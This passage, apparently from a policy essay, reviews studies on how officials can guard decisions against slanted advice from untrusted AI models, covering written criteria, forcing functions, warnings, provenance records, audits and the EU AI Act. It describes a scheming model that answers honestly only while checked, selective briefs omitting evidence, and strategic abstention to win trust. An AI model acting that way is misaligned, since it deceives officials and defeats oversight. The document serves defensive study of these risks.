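Bowkis and colleagues worry more about strategic questions, because people can't always learn from their mistakes in answering them. Physicists believed for decades that an invisible substance carried light, until experiments showed they were wrong. But a government that wrongly concludes that a dangerous AI system is safe may not get a chance to correct its mistake. Most policy mistakes are easier to recover from. If the retraining programme fails, the country has wasted money and time, but a later minister can close it. So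 the case for asking an untrusted model is much stronger when the government can reverse the decision and has a reasonable chance of noticing a mistake.

Carlsmith wants to make more questions safe to ask by automating the research that people can test, then using it to find better ways of judging the research they can't. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could also train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones that they can still check, and use the results to estimate how it will do on problems that nobody can check. The same approach might show whether a model that gives sound advice on old, settled policy questions also does so on newer ones. But Carlsmith acknowledges that the method fails with a scheming model, which could answer honestly only while people can check its work.

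## What can decision-makers and their institutions do?

A minister who limits what the office asks an untrusted model will still sometimes need its help with questions whose answers nobody can check. The office can then protect itself only through how it handles the advice, which it can do without knowing the model's aims.

### Writing down the criteria first

Before consulting the model, the minister's office can write a one-page list of the options, the measure of success, how to combine results from large and small pilots, and what result would justify a national programme. If the model's brief then gives every district equal weight when the office had chosen to give every participant equal weight, the office can ask why.

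The best evidence for thinking before consulting an AI model suggests that the benefit depends on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of conflicting documents and asked them to decide a civic question and defend the decision in an essay. Some had an AI model from the start, some only for the last third of the time, and some not at all. With 30 minutes, people who started without the model wrote better essays than those who had it from the start, and remembered more of the documents. With 10 minutes, those who had the model from the start wrote better essays. People's ratings of their own thinking barely differed between the groups, so they would have been poor judges of which arrangement worked better for them. The retraining decision allows a week, which is enough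 time for an official to read the evaluations before using a chatbot, even if the minister never reads them.

Policy experts may overlook topics if they start from a model's suggestions. In a small study, *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four experts to identify the main topics in interviews about AI policy in India. The two who saw a model's suggestions mostly edited them and agreed on 12 topics, while the two who worked unaided agreed on 27. All four then settled on a final list of 20, including five the model had missed, among them civil society advocacy, and policing and surveillance. A 2026 model would probably miss fewer, but experts may still tend to edit the list they are given. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes the same shift among people writing with an opinionated AI assistant, who moved from producing ideas to judging the assistant's.

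Written criteria may also restrain the model. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), researchers told an AI agent exactly which effect to estimate and, in one version, which variables not to treat as background. The results suggest that the wording of a request influences the analysis less when the user specifies the right method.

Recording a conclusion is riskier than recording criteria. *What's the Difference?* (2026) reviews evidence that people become more certain when AI advice agrees with their first judgement and may discount advice that disagrees. A minister who writes down "extend" may then defend that choice. If the office also includes it in the prompt, the model is more likely to give a sycophantic answer. A probability, such as 60% for extension, is easier to revise, but the office should keep that from the model too.

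A prior view also does not hold firm when a model argues against it, as the analysts who switched sides in Anthropic's experiment showed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) similarly found that pathologists examining tissue samples gave the AI's figure almost as much weight in their final estimates as the figure they had earlier reached alone. Writing the view down is still useful, because it lets someone else see that the minister changed position and ask what evidence caused the change.

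### Making people reason before they see the advice

Software can hide the AI's recommendation until the user has committed to an answer. Researchers call such features cognitive forcing functions. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), they reduce blind acceptance of AI advice more reliably than explanations of the advice do, at least for single decisions. In one set of five studies, explanations helped only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem.

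The same review describes a study closer to the minister's situation, in which 373 people used AI recommendations to judge whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three forcing measures did not reduce bias. Nobody seems to have tested forcing functions against manipulation in a long conversation, where committing once at the start may give little protection by the fifth round of questions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also notes that the measures that best reduced overreliance were often those users found frustrating or cumbersome, so busy officials would have good reason to click through them.

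Decision-makers can also ask the model for evidence on each option but no recommendation. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same with and without recommendations. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying the theme was present, so their mistakes leaned toward false alarms. People who could explore the AI's evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as people with no AI. With a lower standard of evidence, the minister could approve a programme that would otherwise have gone to longer trials.

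More detail also has drawbacks. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians' comments suggested that displays of several options drew their attention away from the patient, while a simple recommendation left them free to think about the case. Only seven of 158 respondents wrote that the AI had made them think harder, and five of those had seen the simple recommendation. A model that makes no recommendation can still choose which evidence to show.

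### When warnings work

A notice telling people that the model may be biased, which would be the easiest protection to provide, failed in two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments.

In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some used a tool that suggested phrases favouring the tests as they wrote. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote unaided. The roughly 30% of them who accepted none of the suggested words shifted too. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

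In the second, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified crops or fracking. The researchers had recorded their views weeks earlier. They warned some participants about the bias before the task and told others afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift in their views. Most participants had found the suggestions reasonable and balanced. The study measured only short-term effects, but it suggests that knowing a model might be slanted may not protect officials who draft with it.

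Telling people about the persuasion afterwards also did little in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a study of 2,012 people choosing a book with an AI's help. The share who kept their chosen book fell by one to five percentage points, depending on the version of the experiment.

Warnings reduced people's errors in Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026). Participants classified images of tissue as healthy or diseased by whether they had more dark or light cells, with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Telling them that the AI was wrong 20% of the time reduced their errors more than telling them it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped, but warned participants still made more mistakes than people who had no AI.

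The difference may be that people could look at the image again and count the cells, while people writing about fracking had no similar way to see how the suggestions had affected their opinions. If so, warning a minister that "this brief may be biased" will achieve little, but saying that "there were ten pilots and this brief covers six" could work well, because the minister would know to look for the other four.

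A warning can also lead people to reject accurate advice. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. The chatbot was arguing for the consensus among academic economists, so the people who resisted it kept their misconceptions.

### Why expertise protects less than experts expect

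Experienced officials need these measures too, though they might think only novices do. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes a neuroscientist who used AI feedback on grant proposals and felt safe because her "mind is active". Requarth grants that she could probably spot bad science in a suggestion. But noticing that your sense of the problem has changed is a different skill. If the model points out a weakness in a draft, the writer starts thinking about that weakness, even if they reject the proposed fix.

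Irrelevant information can affect professionals too. Requarth cites a study in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a criminal sentence, and the number rolled influenced their choice. In a study described earlier, most of the estate agents swayed by false asking prices denied it. Benk and Miller's participants were better at telling true themes from false ones if they knew the material, but the recommendations lowered their standard of evidence just as much whether they knew it or not.

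Knowing how AI works doesn't seem to be enough either. In another study Requarth describes, people used ChatGPT on law school admission questions. Those who knew more about AI were more confident about their performance but judged it less accurately. In a 1997 experiment, people felt better about themselves after a computer praised them, even though the researchers had told them the praise was unrelated to their performance.

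AI may influence experts even though there is evidence that they ignore its good advice, as when experienced radiologists dismiss correct readings. Experts can easily recognise and reject a recommendation that contradicts their diagnosis, but they may not see an AI's choice about which farms to include in an analysis as advice at all. Nobody has yet followed scientists or officials over months to see how far AI shifts the way they think in their own field, and Requarth acknowledges that scientific training may give some protection.

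### The missing "I don't know"

Sometimes the right response is to wait for more evidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes the five experiments, mentioned earlier, in which false AI suggestions made people less willing to admit ignorance. The 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so the effect can't be explained by people sensibly relying on a good source.

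In the fourth experiment, some participants had money riding on their answers, with a reminder before every question.

| | "I don't know" | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, nothing at stake | 32% | 28% |
| AI available, nothing at stake | 2% | 11% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

Putting money at stake made people consult the AI less often and answer more accurately, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without the AI. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the screen whether or not people asked for it. When no money was at stake, the AI reduced the share of "I don't know" responses from 35% to 1%.

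The amounts were tiny (ten cents a question in the third experiment), and film trivia differs from public policy. But the minister in the retraining example can do the equivalent of answering "I don't know" by running longer trials. A confident two-page brief could make those trials look unnecessary. The minister's office could require every brief to state what the evidence can't settle and what it would cost to find out.

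### When good advice stops people looking

Honest advice can also cause harm by ending an inquiry too early. Suppose the minister gives the programme a 50% chance of working, and reading every evaluation would show for certain whether it works. A correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the reading takes time and effort worth 0.15. Without advice, the minister reads everything, because that is worth 0.85 overall, while guessing is worth 0.5. If an honest adviser raises the minister's confidence in the right answer to 90%, deciding at once is worth 0.9, so the minister doesn't read the evaluations. This saves the minister effort, but the country gets the right decision 90% of the time instead of always.

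In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study this problem assuming that the effort an inquiry takes depends on how much uncertainty it removes, so a minister who is nearly certain could settle the matter with little effort. They prove that under this assumption, advice never worsens decisions on average if the world can be in only two states, though it can if there are three.

In their example, a patient has a 30% chance of a mild condition that treatment helps slightly (a gain of 1), a 60% chance of one that treatment makes worse (a loss of 3), and a 10% chance of a severe one that treatment helps a lot (a gain of 3). A doctor without AI runs some tests before deciding. Suppose an AI reveals only whether the condition is severe. The doctor treats the severe cases, but further tests no longer seem worth the effort for everyone else, so patients with the mild condition go untreated.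 Although the AI told the truth, patients' average benefit falls from about 0.36 to 0.30 (with the effort of gathering information measured in natural logarithms).

An adviser with a hidden aim could answer one question accurately and let the minister lose interest in the others. The minister can guard against this by deciding, before getting the advice, which documents somebody will read whatever the advice is.

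### Advisers that sometimes stay silent

If constant answers discourage doubt, an adviser that sometimes declines to answer might help. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions. For each decision, people chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. For one group, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle decisions, and the instructions said that it advised only when its input would be useful. The AI advised everyone on the last two decisions.

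| How people rated their own expertise | Accepted advice from an AI that always advised | Accepted advice from an AI that sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The fall among the less confident could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think the rise among self-rated experts came from relief at having fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own views. All the advice in the study was sound, so persuading experts to take more of it was an improvement.

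The experts became more receptive to the AI that abstained, even though it did so at random and its advice was no better than the other AI's. An untrusted model with a hidden aim could therefore decline to answer questions that don't affect that aim and be more persuasive on the rest. An office should check whether a model abstains when the evidence is weak, and should not trust it more just because it abstains.

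### Tracing arguments and keeping independent staff

Since the analysts in Anthropic's experiment rarely credited the agent whose arguments they repeated, an office can't rely on memory to know where the arguments in a brief came from. It can save conversations with the model and mark each argument in the final brief as the official's own, the model's, or taken from a named document. If every argument against longer trials came from the model, the minister should know that before deciding. Asking people to reflect on their use of AI may also help a little. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who had to reflect on their use of ChatGPT showed about half as much self-serving bias when explaining their results as those who used it freely.

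Tracing where information came from can't reveal an argument that nobody made, so a ministry needs people who can do the analysis without the model. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) warns that reliance on AI could erode people's skills. It proposes "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect those skills, along with technical systems for tracing information, but doesn't test whether these proposals work.

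Some evidence suggests that the staff who check a model's work should not use it for the same task. Vicente and Matute report that in their earlier experiment, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes when they later worked without it. An official who has prepared fifty briefs with a model may therefore reproduce its preferences when working alone. A ministry could have two officials redo the analysis in a few briefs from the original documents and compare the results. If it picks one brief in ten at random, it has only a 10% chance of catching a model that slants a single brief, so it should choose the most important briefs instead.

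### Rules for chatbots in government

Published guidance covers little of this. AlgorithmWatch reviewed guidance in Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the EU and found that it commonly warned officials about false statements and discrimination. Under Britain's AI Playbook, officials should keep "meaningful human control" and review AI outputs, which assumes that they can identify what the AI contributed. Germany's federal guidelines call for traceable results and let each authority decide in which steps it can use AI without losing traceability. Switzerland's national AI centre goes further and requires officials to be able to justify any decision based on a generative tool's results, but it doesn't explain how.

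Some of the advice may increase the risk. Several guides tell officials to add context to their prompts, such as the name of the minister who will read the answer. In AlgorithmWatch's tests, such details sometimes reversed the model's assessment of the evidence. The German guidelines and a guide from Cambridge's Bennett School more usefully recommend trying several prompts for the same task.

AlgorithmWatch wants officials to treat every AI output as a first draft containing choices they didn't make, and to show how they accepted or challenged those choices. In the retraining brief, this would mean replacing the label "prepared with AI" with a note readers can act on, saying that the model chose the measure of success and listed the options. But officials would first have to notice the choices, and the experiments above suggest they may not always do so.

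Records of officials' conversations with AI models help only if somebody reads them. An auditor comparing the conversations could see that forty officials received the same slanted answer, which none of them could see alone. The records should therefore include the prompts, the answers, the model version and the changes people made. However, strict rules may lead officials who fear publication of their prompts to move to private accounts. Research that AlgorithmWatch cites suggests that undocumented use of AI is already widespread in public administration.

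Buying from more than one supplier makes comparison possible and limits the damage from a loyalty planted in one company's model. Britain already uses several suppliers, with the Cabinet Office moving to Google's Gemini and the Ministry of Justice having arranged ChatGPT for 2,500 civil servants. But each department still gets only one model's advice on a given decision. The retraining minister benefits only if their office puts important questions to both models, and comparing the answers won't reveal biases that the models share.

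### Would the EU's ban cover a selective brief?

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. It applies to anyone who sells, supplies or uses such a system, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers a system only if it meets all of several conditions.

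Take the earlier case in which five pilots succeeded and five failed, but the brief reported four successes and one failure.

| What the ban requires | Does the brief meet it? |
|---|---|
| Subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones | Arguably, if someone designed the slant; doubtful if it arose by accident in training |
| The aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision | Probably, since the minister's estimate rises from 50% to 89% |
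| A decision the person would not otherwise have taken | Only if the missing evidence would have changed the minister's mind |
| Significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Uncertain, and often the hardest to show |

An AI system can fall under the ban even if every sentence it writes is true. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban count misleading information, as well as false information, as a possible means of deception. The ban can also apply when nobody intended the harm.

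The ban probably wouldn't cover the original six-pilot brief, because a minister who had read about all ten pilots would still have put the chance that extension was right at 80%, and might well have made the same decision. The need to show harm is another obstacle to applying the ban. The Act's preamble refers to important effects on health or financial interests. Workers who spend a year on a useless course might qualify, but a modest waste of public money spread over millions of taxpayers seems much less likely to.

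The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the ban doesn't cover much of the strategic advice where a hidden aim would be most dangerous. To enforce the ban, a regulator would have to discover that the advice was slanted and then show what the minister would otherwise have done. A page of criteria written before consulting the model would be some of the best evidence of that. The ban may deter a company from building a hidden loyalty into a model, but it offers little protection against accidental bias in an ordinary brief.

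### What caution costs

Every procedure described here takes time. Benk and Miller's participants spent 48.5 seconds on each decision when they explored the evidence themselves and 28.9 seconds when they got a recommendation, and they were no more accurate overall when they explored it themselves. The policy experts in Choi's study labelled documents at 225 words a minute with AI suggestions and 96 without. A ministry that forbids such suggestions will get through fewer documents and may miss something as a result.

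Checking can also wear people out. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments found AI recommendations so burdensome to assess that they stopped using them, losing any useful information they contained.

Some advice may not need elaborate defences. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Neither a conversation with ChatGPT nor one with another person changed their decisions. ChatGPT had no hidden agenda, so the study is weak evidence about biased advisers, but it is a reason not to treat every conversation as dangerous.

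Whether a strict screening procedure is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is bad and how much harm it does. Suppose that 90 of 100 briefs are sound and each brings 1 unit of benefit, while the other 10 each do 3 units of damage. Following all of them yields a net benefit of 60. A strict procedure that stops eight of the bad briefs but also leads the minister to reject 27 of the sound ones yields 57, slightly less than following them all. If each bad brief does 9 units of damage, following them all yields 0 and the procedure yields 45. The two approaches break even when each bad brief does about 3.4 units of damage, before counting the officials' time.
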